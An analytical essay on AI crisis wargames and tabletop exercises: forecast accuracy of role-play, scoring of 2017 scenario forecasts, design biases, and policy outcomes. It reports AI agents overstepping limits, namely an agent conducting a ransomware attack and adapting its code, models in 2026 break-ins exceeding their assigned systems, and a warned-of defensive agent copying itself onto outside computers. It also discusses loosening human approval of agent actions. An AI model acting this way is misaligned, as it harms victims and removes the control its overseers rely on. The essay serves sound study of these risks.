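The advantage seems to come from players interacting with one another. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting out the roles. Across nine conflicts, students' predictions were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates' 31%, while groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. This supports Schelling's view that a person thinking alone will miss what an opponent would have done.

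In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, 106 unaided forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. This is mildly reassuring about exercises like RAND's, in which junior analysts sometimes play cabinet members. Forecasters did better when they compared a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way, and were right 45% of the time, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

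Repeating a role-play also improved accuracy. The most common result was correct for seven of Green's eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of 14 groups predicted this, though most of the others predicted something close to it. More runs would not have corrected the error, because the groups tended to make the same mistake.

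### Doubts about the tests

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and only the one between Iraq and Syria involved countries close to war. Some commentators on his first paper suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green chose the three new conflicts to match types on which game theorists had published predictions. The game theorists' accuracy on these rose to 39%, while role-play reached 63%. A blog post on the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), reports another objection from a commentator named Bolton, that designing a role-play takes some knowledge of game theory. A role-play does depend partly on its designer's understanding of the conflict, because someone has to decide which parties and choices matter.

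Hindsight is a bigger worry, because for six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict ended and could have left out tempting wrong answers without meaning to. But the people using unaided judgement chose from the same lists. For the other two conflicts, the football and nurses' disputes, the researchers wrote the lists beforehand, and role-play was still right 71% of the time on average, compared with about 39% for unaided judgement.

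The research also came from a small circle. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first paper, 119 came from earlier work by Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, and his colleagues. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) says he also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. Armstrong argued for leaving out the conflict without an opponent, the only one in which game theorists had beaten role-players (84% to 76%). His reason was sensible and he had published it before, but he already knew the results when he applied it. Armstrong and Green both asked believers in game theory to repeat the tests. Nobody outside their circle seems to have done so, and the exact size of role-play's advantage remains uncertain.

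Even if the 62% figure is accurate, it doesn't carry over to games about AI. Green's participants chose from a list that included the actual outcome, and guessing would have been right 28% of the time. No organiser in 2017 could have written a list that was sure to include the events of 2026. Green's participants also read descriptions of real situations, whereas the organiser of an AI game has to invent much of the technology.

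The players also had to predict only one decision. If a crisis depended on five decisions and players had an independent 62% chance of predicting each one, they would get all five right about 9% of the time (0.62^5). Role-play presumably works because people under pressure in a role behave somewhat like the people they represent, which is little help in predicting what a machine will be able to do in ten years.

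### The 2017 scenarios, scored

The contributors to the Arizona scenario book had to make that kind of forecast, and they did it without role-play. Nearly ten years later, five of their forecasts compare with events as follows:

| Forecast | Date given | Mark in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic audio and video become indistinguishable from real recordings | None | Happened |
| Anyone can produce a four-paragraph email that reads as if a close friend wrote it | 2030 | Happened |
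| Autonomous cyberweapons start to appear | Before 2032 | Partly happened |
| AI makes market manipulation larger and more effective | None | Too vague to score |
| False signals and hasty responses start a large war | None | Not happened |

The Origins Project called convincing synthetic audio and video inevitable but did not specify who had to be fooled. If the fakes only had to fool an ordinary person on a video call, the forecast has come true. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational company had paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call in which the other participants were fake. A forensic laboratory would be harder to fool, and if that is the standard, "partly happened" might be a fairer rating.

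The email forecast came true early. Widely available chatbots can write four paragraphs in a particular person's style if given some of that person's old messages. The contributors also thought that such forgeries, together with better hacking, might in extreme cases make mass communication on the internet unworkable, but this has not happened.

The autonomous cyberweapon they describe would have to do much more. It would work inside an isolated network with almost no contact with its makers, hide, copy itself to survive partial destruction, and decide for itself when to strike. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported an attack with some of these features. An AI agent broke into a server through a known flaw, moved on to a database, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote a ransom note. Shivam, in *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat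 landscape*, describes the best evidence that no person was typing the commands. When a login failed, the agent tested two explanations, rewrote its own code and got in 31 seconds later.

Oddly, the agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, according to Hindustan Times' *World's first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*. The contributors had warned that such weapons might become less predictable as they spread from military to civilian targets.

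But the agent also set up a way to report to its handlers every 30 minutes. Sysdig's Michael Clark explained in Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* that a person set up the operation, pointed it at the victim and provided the servers behind it. Separately, researchers have built a cheap AI worm that spreads between devices without human direction, as Page (2026) describes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. No publicly known attack seems to combine all the abilities the contributors described, but their forecast still has more than five years to run.

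The market forecast has no date or threshold. Programs have learned to manipulate simulated markets, but scoring the forecast would require knowing how much manipulation on real exchanges is due to AI. That is hard to measure because successful manipulators conceal what they do. The worst case, in which markets stop serving their economic function, has not happened.

No false signal has started a large war. In the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, misinformation hardened both sides' positions but did not start the fighting. But a decade without such a war is weak evidence about the forecast, because if the risk were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of getting through ten years safely would still be about 90%.

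The contributors seem to have known fairly well which of their forecasts to trust. They called convincing fakes inevitable, and the emails and cyberweapons likely. About markets they wrote only that AI "can amplify" manipulation, and about war that "concerning scenarios can be painted". The more successful forecasts also concerned what software would be able to do. The forecasts about markets and war depend on what traders, regulators and governments decide, and role-play helped predict decisions in Green's tests.

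The remaining scenarios are harder to score because nothing in the gradual disempowerment story is due before 2030, and the runaway scheduler story has no date.

### Who deserves the credit?

None of these forecasts came from the workshop's debates, because the organisers compiled the book beforehand. The contributors deserve some credit for them, but much of what they described had already been published, as their own reading lists show.

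For synthetic video, they cited Face2Face, a 2016 system that could change a person's facial expressions in a video in real time. For forged messages, they cited a 2016 presentation by two researchers who had automated spear phishing (tricking people with personally tailored messages) on Twitter. DARPA had already held its contest between hacking programs. Paul Scharre had published a report on the risks of autonomous weapons a year before the workshop, and the *New York Times* had covered it. The theory behind the runaway scheduler came from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

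A well-read person could therefore have put together much of the list without the workshop. The contributors seem to have added dates for two of the five forecasts and some useful combinations, such as forged signals reaching a military that has automated its response. The successful forecasts are better evidence for following technical research closely than for holding a workshop.

The biggest omission was the general-purpose language model. The contributors expected software that could write like a person, but they listed it separately from programs for finding software flaws and running networks of hijacked computers. They did not foresee that one model would write both the emails and the attack code, or that companies would sell such models to the public or let anyone download them. They expected autonomous cyberweapons to come from states first. Secret state weapons may exist, but even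 the suspected Chinese state hackers of 2025 used Anthropic's commercial AI. According to Financial Express, Microsoft researchers think the people behind the 2026 ransom attack probably used a model that anyone can download.

The book also contains nothing about a race between AI developers, although Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the workshop. It has no scenario about mass unemployment or AI-designed viruses, both of which RAND now uses in its exercises. Participants may have suggested some of these, since the organisers did not use every idea they received.

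In a list of technical problems, the book warned that a defensive agent with badly configured boundaries might copy itself onto other organisations' computers and start acting there. That warning has aged well. The Anthropic and OpenAI models behind the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 were not guarding a network, but they too had gone beyond the systems they were supposed to work on.

Organisers could test fairly easily whether playing a game improves forecasts more than just reading the briefing. They could ask players for dated forecasts with probabilities before and after the game, and ask people who had only read the briefing for the same. RAND is well placed to try this because it sets its scenarios so close to the present that it would not have to wait ten years for the answers.

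## What can make a game's result misleading?

Green could check his role-plays against how the real conflicts had ended. An AI exercise has no known outcome to check against, so readers have to judge its result by how the organisers designed and ran it. Professional wargamers have drawn up long lists of what to look for. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) list how each part of a military wargame can fail, from its objectives to its audience. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. One objective they discuss is winning support for a military doctrine, so a healthy game could still leave its audience believing something false.

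### Scenarios that contain their own conclusions

Designers often choose the crisis they want and then invent the events that lead up to it. H. A. DeWeerd, a scenario specialist at RAND, described this habit in a 1974 article, summarised in the blog post *DeWeerd* (2007). Some of it is unavoidable, since a game about losing control of an AI has to begin with someone losing control or about to lose it. It becomes a problem when the designer also fixes the thing the game is supposed to test. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a crisis that opens with China mobilised and committed to war, American forces out of position and American politicians divided, so China always wins.

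The fault can be much harder to spot. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a game he watched in 2000 at the US Naval War College, where he later headed the wargaming department. The scenario put the American side on the brink of war, and it had to decide very fast to avoid terrible losses. A few experts on the control team played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive action. The commanders struck first and won decisively. The official report praised the computer networks that had made the commanders so fast. Rubel thought the result invalid because no real government would have decided that way.

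The designers of Intelligence Rising made a similar choice openly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to lead players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought. A player who leaves with that belief has learned what the designers wanted to teach. The game's pace was later found to be closer to reality than the designers' estimates, but that was luck, because they had not meant it as a forecast.

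CSIS's remedy is to write several scenarios where war starts in different ways, a task that generative AI has made easy. This works only if the designers vary the assumption that people disagree about. Ten scenarios about a race to AGI will not help if the first country to finish gains a decisive advantage in all of them. Weuve and colleagues consider a restriction legitimate when the game's purpose requires it, and Rubel thinks leaving things out often makes the remaining relationships easier to see. Both points are fair, as long as the game's report lists what the designers left out.

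### The wrong players, with nothing to lose

Intelligence Rising's players have mostly been young, educated, affluent people from Europe and North America. The facilitators noticed that they were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In almost every game, someone championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the players' own views or a team's cynical attempt to gain soft power.

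Recruiting more senior players, the usual remedy, may help less than one would expect. In a Hoover Institution interview, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the institution's wargaming programme, says that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games about grand strategy, where her undergraduates play much like experienced officials. Similarly, Green's experts did little better than novices at unaided prediction. For AI exercises, finding people who know how Chinese officials think may be more urgent than recruiting more former senior officials.

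Rubel says that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality. Even the right players know that nobody will die. Rubel adds that no subordinate is there to protest when a commander puts a unit in danger, and that players don't need to save anything for after the last turn. In Cold War games, American players often lost their amphibious groups because they had left the ships in exposed positions. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, agree that games push players towards action.

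This bias does not always determine how players act. RAND's social scientists and the officials who gamed Berlin were cautious, and Schneider finds that Americans of all kinds usually begin by gathering intelligence and playing for time, which she calls the "throat-clearing move". So a reader cannot assume that every game exaggerates the danger of war and discount its results accordingly.

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, reply that players do have something at stake, because they must act in front of others and take responsibility for the consequences. They argue that this makes a game more like real experience than a book or film is. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, make a related argument for using games rather than questionnaires. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts that games may be more lifelike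 than surveys but doubts that this is enough when the real decision could destroy cities. Organisers can at least address the problem that a game has no future after its last turn, by not telling players which turn is the last.

### A referee with a theory

Rubel distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires decide what happens. Umpires often know what situation the sponsor needs by a certain turn, so they look at the players' moves and work out what must have happened in the fighting to get there. Rubel thinks these games are still useful for finding flaws in a plan, but that nobody should use them to predict who would win. Tecott, who also taught at the Naval War College, says that umpires work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without admitting it.

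The most famous accusation of cheating by a wargame's umpires is probably unfair. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through their plan, and when American bombers sank one of their carriers, the umpires returned it to play. Historians have treated this as a sign of arrogance, but Rubel defends the umpires because the hit came from a lucky roll for bombers attacking in level flight, which had rarely hit ships. The staff's real mistake was to ignore a question raised during the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on Midway. Taking it seriously would have meant admitting that the attack might not achieve the surprise the plan depended on.

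Dice rolls can also make a game's result misleading. In one of Rubel's classes, a small fleet crushed a larger one after five rolls in a row came up one or two on a ten-sided die. The chance of that is 0.2^5, or about three in ten thousand, but the class played the game only once and had no other result to compare it with.

Fixed rules still reflect the designer's beliefs, but critics can find those beliefs in the rulebook. Tecott suggests that referees could also draw on the detailed models that military analysts use to estimate how a battle would go. Those models would help with the Taiwan part of an AI game, but nobody has a comparable model of whether an advanced AI would turn on its makers. In Intelligence Rising, the ruling on that question can decide whether everybody loses.

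### Sponsors, organisers and missing notes

A sponsor often has a budget to defend or a plan to promote. According to PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the outcome, and leaked results that helped their cause. Goldblum and Reddie's *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023) warns that in the worst case referees could steer a game towards a result that justifies the sponsor's programme. Money also discourages criticism afterwards, because few people want to hear that an expensive game they paid for was worthless. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* puts the cost of one American exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, at 250 million dollars.

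Sponsors can also ignore a good game. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly suggested that the US Navy would need island bases on the way to the Philippines before it could defeat Japan. Supporters of sailing straight from Hawaii to the Philippines kept defending the plan until the mid-1930s. Rubel recommends that someone without a stake in the result should sponsor a game, or at least analyse it, and that the head of the sponsoring organisation should hear the findings before the staff can edit them. He does not think hiring contractors solves the problem, because they hope for more work.

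Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the Long Term Future Fund, and later a private donor, funded their work. Facilitators received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, though about half the games were unpaid. A more serious problem is that they were reporting on a game they had designed themselves, and they add that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their sincere worry about AI could influence what they noticed at least as much as a modest fee could.

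Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Schneider says that reports from the 1960s quote players word for word, including the remark about bombing Vietnam "back into the Stone Age", while later reports mostly contain a summary by someone who had seen the notes. She blames the disappearance of stenographers, embarrassment over candid remarks, and the wish to please sponsors. Reddie (2024) adds that organisers often collect data only incidentally, keep it private, and treat a game's design as their intellectual property.

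One reason to hold closed sessions is that officials may not make a remark they expect to see in print. But an organiser can withhold names and still publish the scenario, the rules, each group's moves and the reasons it gave. Schneider had to publish her design and data to get one of her studies into an academic journal, and Goldblum and Reddie's team published its game manual.

### Playing something cleverer than yourself

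Schelling's point that nobody can list what would never occur to them applies especially to a person playing the role of an advanced AI. Perla and McGrady say that even expert red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews". Their example is a game about the Iraq war. Its American designers would hardly have included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, although it badly damaged the United States' standing in the Arab world. They could have thought of it without superhuman intelligence if they had been willing to imagine their own side behaving badly.

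When a person plays the AI, a human victory is poor evidence that a safeguard would work, because the humans have beaten only one person's plan and a real AI might be cleverer. A loss is more informative, since the humans would presumably lose to a cleverer AI too, provided the referee gave the player only abilities that a real AI could have.

League and Dawson would let AI systems play. They hope for surprises like one in *Star Trek*, when the android Data stops trying to beat a grandmaster and plays for an endless stalemate. Language models do bring in ideas that the people in the room don't have, although they sometimes just repeat history. Organisers could also compensate for the limits of a human who plays the AI by showing that player everyone's secret orders, or by having several experts share the role. They would have to decide how big an advantage to give, and a big enough one would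 settle the result before play began.

### What a few runs can show

Even a fair game can mislead if it is played too few times, because a possible outcome may never appear. If an outcome occurs in a share *p* of all possible plays, the chance that it never appears in *n* plays is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the outcome were more common than that, *n* plays would have had at least a 95% chance of showing it.

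RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, so an outcome that never appeared could still occur in up to about 53% of plays (the 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/4)). Likewise, players in all four sessions wanted to work with China against the rogue AI, but the share of such groups that would want to could be as low as 47%.

| Runs | Never seen: could occur in up to | Seen every time: could occur in as few as |
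|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 (Robot Insurgency) | 53% | 47% |
| 6 (Two Moonshots) | 39% | 61% |
| 43 (Intelligence Rising) | 7% | 93% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

Seeing a rare outcome takes many runs. An organiser would have to run the game 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that happens in one play out of 20.

These figures assume that the outcome has the same chance in every run and that no run affects another. Neither is true of these exercises. RAND changed its materials between runs and had very different groups of players. Three facilitators ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising between them, and what they learned in one game could influence their rulings in the next. If those 43 games carried only as much information as ten independent ones (an invented figure), the upper bound would rise from 7% to 26%. The facilitators filled in their record form for only 17 games,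 so the bound is 16% for a detail that nobody would remember without notes.

Counting how often a finding recurs across different games is even riskier. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. Its system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and organisers kept inviting the same experts, so one person's favourite idea could look like a pattern. He also imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. The losses seem to show a weakness in the ship, but in one of the games the umpires sank them to give the headquarters staff something to report.

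Above all, the bound describes only the game, not the world. If the rules make an outcome impossible, it won't occur even in a thousand runs. League and Dawson, writing about AI players, describe a butcher resting a thumb on the scale, so that weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. A rulebook can distort results in the same way.

Agreement between games with different designs is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share a bias. According to War on the Rocks, the findings of the Pentagon's Sigma games about Vietnam, which ran from 1962 to 1967, stayed consistent while the players, the situation and the design changed. A finding from the first game was that American troops, once sent, would be there for a long time. But the Sigma games all came from one government, and people probably remember them because they were right.

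### The argument about evidence

This dispute is as old as crisis gaming. Robert Levine, an early critic of the method at RAND, debated it with Schelling and William Jones in a 1964 exchange described in *Crisis Games and RAND*. Levine later republished the exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later: Plus C'est Deja Vu*. Schelling's defence was that games can produce ideas that would never have occurred to an analyst. Critics are still useful on that view, because such an idea is valuable only if someone then checks whether it is true.

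Rubel explains why games can't do that checking. He draws on John Hanley, who sorted problems by how much is unknown. With good intelligence, a navy can calculate the chance of finding a submarine in a stretch of ocean. When two opponents choose freely, the answer depends on their choices. In many problems of war, people do not even know which factors matter or what the other side's leaders value. A loosely structured game can handle such a problem, but its answers will be imprecise. Rubel calls them "indicative", meaning that they point to possibilities and to causes that may be at work.

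Some lessons are more reliable than that. In one homeland security game, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they would not get federal help unless they formally requested it. That was a fact about the law, whatever happened in the game. Rubel also points out that when players sit in separate rooms and use real procedures, they really are communicating and giving orders, even though the war is imaginary. An organiser can treat records of this as experimental data. An AI exercise could similarly measure how long officials take to find out who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

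In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed using digital games and social-science methods to collect replicable data from large numbers of human players. Goldblum and Reddie later gave the example of testing whether hypersonic missiles make nuclear war more likely. Researchers would run many games with the missiles and many without, assigning players at random and keeping everything else the same, because a single game provides no comparison.

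Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also encourage political scientists to run experimental games, but they think games are more useful for explaining why players did something than for predicting outcomes. Tecott finds this too modest, because anyone who understands the causes of a decision should be able to predict similar decisions a little better. Tecott's argument seems right for decisions, but it would not extend to an AI's capabilities, which players' decisions cannot reveal.

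Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer complain in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) that the "guild-like communities" around wargaming have often resisted advances in social science. Rubel had called for a guild 15 years earlier, but he wanted it to set common standards and publish a refereed journal, so he and the three later writers disagree less than their use of the word "guild" suggests.

Experiments are the best available answer to many of these problems, because a bias that affects both versions of a game equally does not change the difference between them. Experiments do not help when the bias affects what the researchers are varying. If a referee believes that playbooks work, the groups that have one will do better, however many times the researchers repeat the game. This is another reason to write the rules down beforehand.

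### When an exercise does harm

A misleading game can do more damage than a misleading report, because people remember the game as something that happened to them. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the President in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack. The organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Perla and McGrady consider that number far too high. Nunn later told Congress about weeks of simulated "shock, stress, and horror" and said the country was unprepared. Organisers of other exercises then reused some of Dark Winter's assumptions for different diseases.

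Stories like this can also influence government spending. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about biological terrorism, and it reportedly affected him more than his official briefings had. The White House ran a game about bioterrorism in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been well spent, but a threat without a thriller or a game about it would have had a harder time getting the President's attention, however likely it was.

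AI exercises could draw attention away from likelier risks in the same way, since a two-hour game can fit in an attack on Los Angeles but not a slow loss of human skill or judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players worry first about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, then about catastrophe as the game advanced. They count this as broadening players' views, and it may be, but the AI in the game had also become more dangerous by then. Asking players a few months later what worries them would be a better test. Perla and McGrady suggest lowering the risk by creating tension without exaggerating the facts. Dark Winter could have used one or two cases and left the players to imagine the rest.

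People can also mistake an exercise for a real attack. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American fighters took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a US diplomatic account from the time, according to which built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the fighters, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

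An adversary can also misread an exercise. During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces made unusual preparations. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but left uncertain how widespread that fear was.

A discussion around a table carries little of this risk, which grows when exercises run on the same networks as real operations. NATO staff used an AI system to help write exercise material in September 2026. In a scenario from a Eurasia Review article, one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends a response. The label "exercise" gets lost on the way, and an officer sees three reports that agree because they all come from the same fiction. Nobody has reported such an accident. The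 article recommends labels that survive copying and summarising, access rights that expire when the exercise ends, and tests in which staff remove a label to see what happens. The 1979 case supports the general idea of such safeguards, since checks that did not depend on the false data caught the error.

### Do the remedies help?

As early as 1990, Niblack and Kanter designed a RAND game that they could rerun after changing a key variable, with a system for recording play (*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*). But the method is expensive, and Schneider says most games at the Department of Defense still run once, or once a year.

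Researchers who ran a game many times have learned things they could not have learned from a single game. Goldblum and Reddie's team built SIGNAL, a game in which researchers control which weapons each player has. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, with players using them in place of larger ones. Schneider's team ran a crisis game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems for three years, with 580 players in about 115 teams. They found that cyber operations led to escalation by making players overconfident rather than afraid and uncertain.

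Those results show that experiments can settle questions about how people play. But there is hardly any evidence that the remedies make games better at predicting how the same people would act in a real crisis. Researchers could gather some by running experimental games on past crises that the players do not recognise, as Green did with smaller disputes.

The evidence for varying the players is better. When Schneider's team ran a game with NATO officers, the officers generally understood the risks of attacking an opponent's nuclear forces. Military officers in South America, which has no nuclear weapons, were more willing to attack those forces early and aggressively in the same game. Schneider suspects the groups differed because NATO officers have spent 50 years hearing about nuclear stability. If she had stopped after the NATO sessions, their caution could easily have seemed typical of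 military officers in general.

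## What have the exercises changed in policy and in technical research?

An exercise can influence policy even when its results are unreliable. Dark Winter probably exaggerated how easily smallpox spreads, but Sam Nunn still presented its lesson to Congress. It is harder to tell what the AI exercises have changed, because governments and companies rarely explain what led to a decision.

The best evidence that an exercise changed policy or research is a document whose writers say they drew on it. Writers can still credit an exercise that made little difference, so it helps to check what they were planning beforehand. A change that followed an exercise is weaker evidence, since the organisers may have already planned it. Many exercises have produced only recommendations that no one has publicly adopted.

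### A playbook that credits two exercises

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It explains how companies that build, supply or use AI can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them to the agency, and what the agency may do with the information. CISA developed it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies and other governments.

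When CISA announced the playbook, it credited two tabletop exercises from 2024. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. About 150 specialists took part, and Jen Easterly, the agency's director, said their insights had shaped the playbook. This is probably the clearest published link between an AI exercise and a government document.

The first exercise took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts spent four hours practising how to share information and respond together to a simulated security incident involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CISA was already working on the playbook and expected to publish it by the end of the year, so the exercise cannot be the reason it exists, though it may well have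 improved it.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* states that the exercises aimed to find out what conventional cyber incidents would not reveal about sharing information. This is a sensible use of a tabletop exercise because the people who would have to follow a procedure can try it before it is final. However, the announcement does not identify anything in the playbook that the players added or changed. CISA could show what changed, if anything, by publishing the draft from before the first exercise alongside the final version.

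The playbook also depends on companies choosing to use it. The cybersecurity news publisher Information Security Media Group reported that participation in CISA's threat-sharing work had plummeted, and that the agency's advisory committee had called for an overhaul of the collaborative in June 2024. The exercises were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because all the participants had already agreed to cooperate. An organiser could test it by giving some players a reason to keep quiet, such as a lawyer's warning about lawsuits.

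### The Army's search for faster defences

On 27 April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise, with executives from 14 technology and cybersecurity companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed and ran the exercise. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

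Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary's AI attacks in repeated salvos, adapting to the Army's defences arguably faster than a human defender could keep up. Each executive suggested a response, and officers and officials asked questions. The organisers did not simulate the fighting move by move, so despite the headline, the event was closer to a seminar than a wargame.

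After the exercise, the Army planned to buy some existing AI tools and have two cyber defence units test them. Army Cyber Command may run its trials in cycles of 30 to 90 days before any formal purchase, according to Axios. The Army had already set the money aside before the exercise, which therefore probably had more influence on which tools it would try than on whether it would try any.

The exercise had a clearer effect on policy. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 things during the day and said that none of them was a product. The most important was that the Army needed to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. He told his staff to develop a "risk acceptance continuum", which would let agents do more without human approval as the threat grew. In peacetime, for example, an agent might only warn an operator about an intruder, while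 in a war it might cut off the intruder without asking.

Eubank says the exercise taught him this, which is good evidence that it put the policy on the Army's agenda, but not that the policy is right. Once attacks are assumed to come faster than people can respond, a rule that a person must approve every response is bound to fail. That assumption is plausible, given how quickly the agent in the July 2026 ransom attack corrected its own mistake, but it leaves the dangers of greater autonomy unexplored. Some of the executives giving advice also work for companies that sell automated defences.

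The Arizona contributors worried that a defensive system would mistake routine maintenance for an attack and block it. Participants in the Army's own discussion considered how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents, and an adversary could try the same on the Army's. A forged intrusion might persuade a defensive agent to disconnect a healthy network in the middle of a battle. The next exercise could include such a false alarm, so that officers see what harm the policy can do when the agent is wrong.

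### What European officials asked for

In July 2026 Shamir and colleagues published the results of their exercises for German, Dutch and French officials. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, had developed the exercises together. In the exercises, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government publicly backed.

The players struggled to agree on when a wave of attacks had become a national crisis. They had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had funded, and damaging something it considered a strategic asset.

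The officials wanted governments to agree on thresholds for declaring a crisis, review how exposed critical infrastructure was, and build their own capacity to evaluate AI models. They also wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long. For public communication, they found specific advice for the people most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

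Their final priority was to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. This may be the easiest to carry out, because a ministry could put a reporting requirement in its next contract without waiting for a new law. Such a requirement would not help with the model in the second turn, which anyone could download and whose developer had no contract with the government.

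Thresholds need to be defined more carefully, because European ministers could end up arguing about whether they had reached one, as the NATO allies did in Schelling's game. A countable trigger, such as the number of hospitals without working computers, would leave less to dispute, although attackers who knew the number could stay just below it.

None of the three governments appears to have announced a policy based on the exercises, but only five months have passed since publication. The ideas were not new. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had pointed out, without using a game, that there were no clear thresholds for treating a loss of control as an emergency and that independent checks on developers were limited. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both that report and the one on the exercises.

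The exercises may therefore have done more to persuade officials than to show what they needed. That could still be valuable, because an official who has spent an hour unable to tell whether there is a crisis may be more willing to fund a remedy than one who has read about the problem. To test this, the organisers would have to ask participants months later what they had done differently.

### Recommendations that keep coming back

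In Shenk and colleagues' ten games, the AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers the seven games in which China exploited domestic unrest over AI. The main needs identified in these games resemble those identified by the European officials and in the earlier study of loss of control.

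| Need | Pandemic games | Domestic-unrest games | European officials | Loss-of-control study (no game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **See the danger sooner** | Biological surveillance; monitoring the spread of weapons | Government visibility into advanced AI development | Independent evaluation of models; reviews of cyberdefences | Shared criteria for detection; tracking of computing power |
| **Know when to escalate** | Thresholds for escalation and deterrence, a key issue | Clear escalation strategies | Thresholds agreed before a crisis | Escalation protocols and regular drills |
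| **Learn more from developers** | Not a main finding | Partnerships before a crisis | Regular information, with public money as leverage | Mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| **Work with other countries** | Not a main finding | Joint attribution and response with allies | Arrangements that can start quickly | International coordination |

In its synthesis of the 17 European games, RAND looked for the same things as in its American ones. That makes the reports easier to compare but also makes similar answers more likely.

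The recommendations from the study without a game are so close to the others that a well-informed analyst could probably have written the general list without any players. The games add more when they expose a choice. In the pandemic exercises, players' advice depended on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them, and on whether they thought AI made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or changed the threat altogether. A government would have to take a position on both questions before it could write a useful playbook.

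Players in the unrest games concluded that China's messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, whether or not the messages were convincing. RAND therefore recommends treating public trust as a matter of national security and supporting it with worker retraining, AI education and credible safety commitments from companies. Because the campaign was scripted, the games cannot show whether such messages would work, but researchers could test that by measuring how people with different levels of trust respond to the same message.

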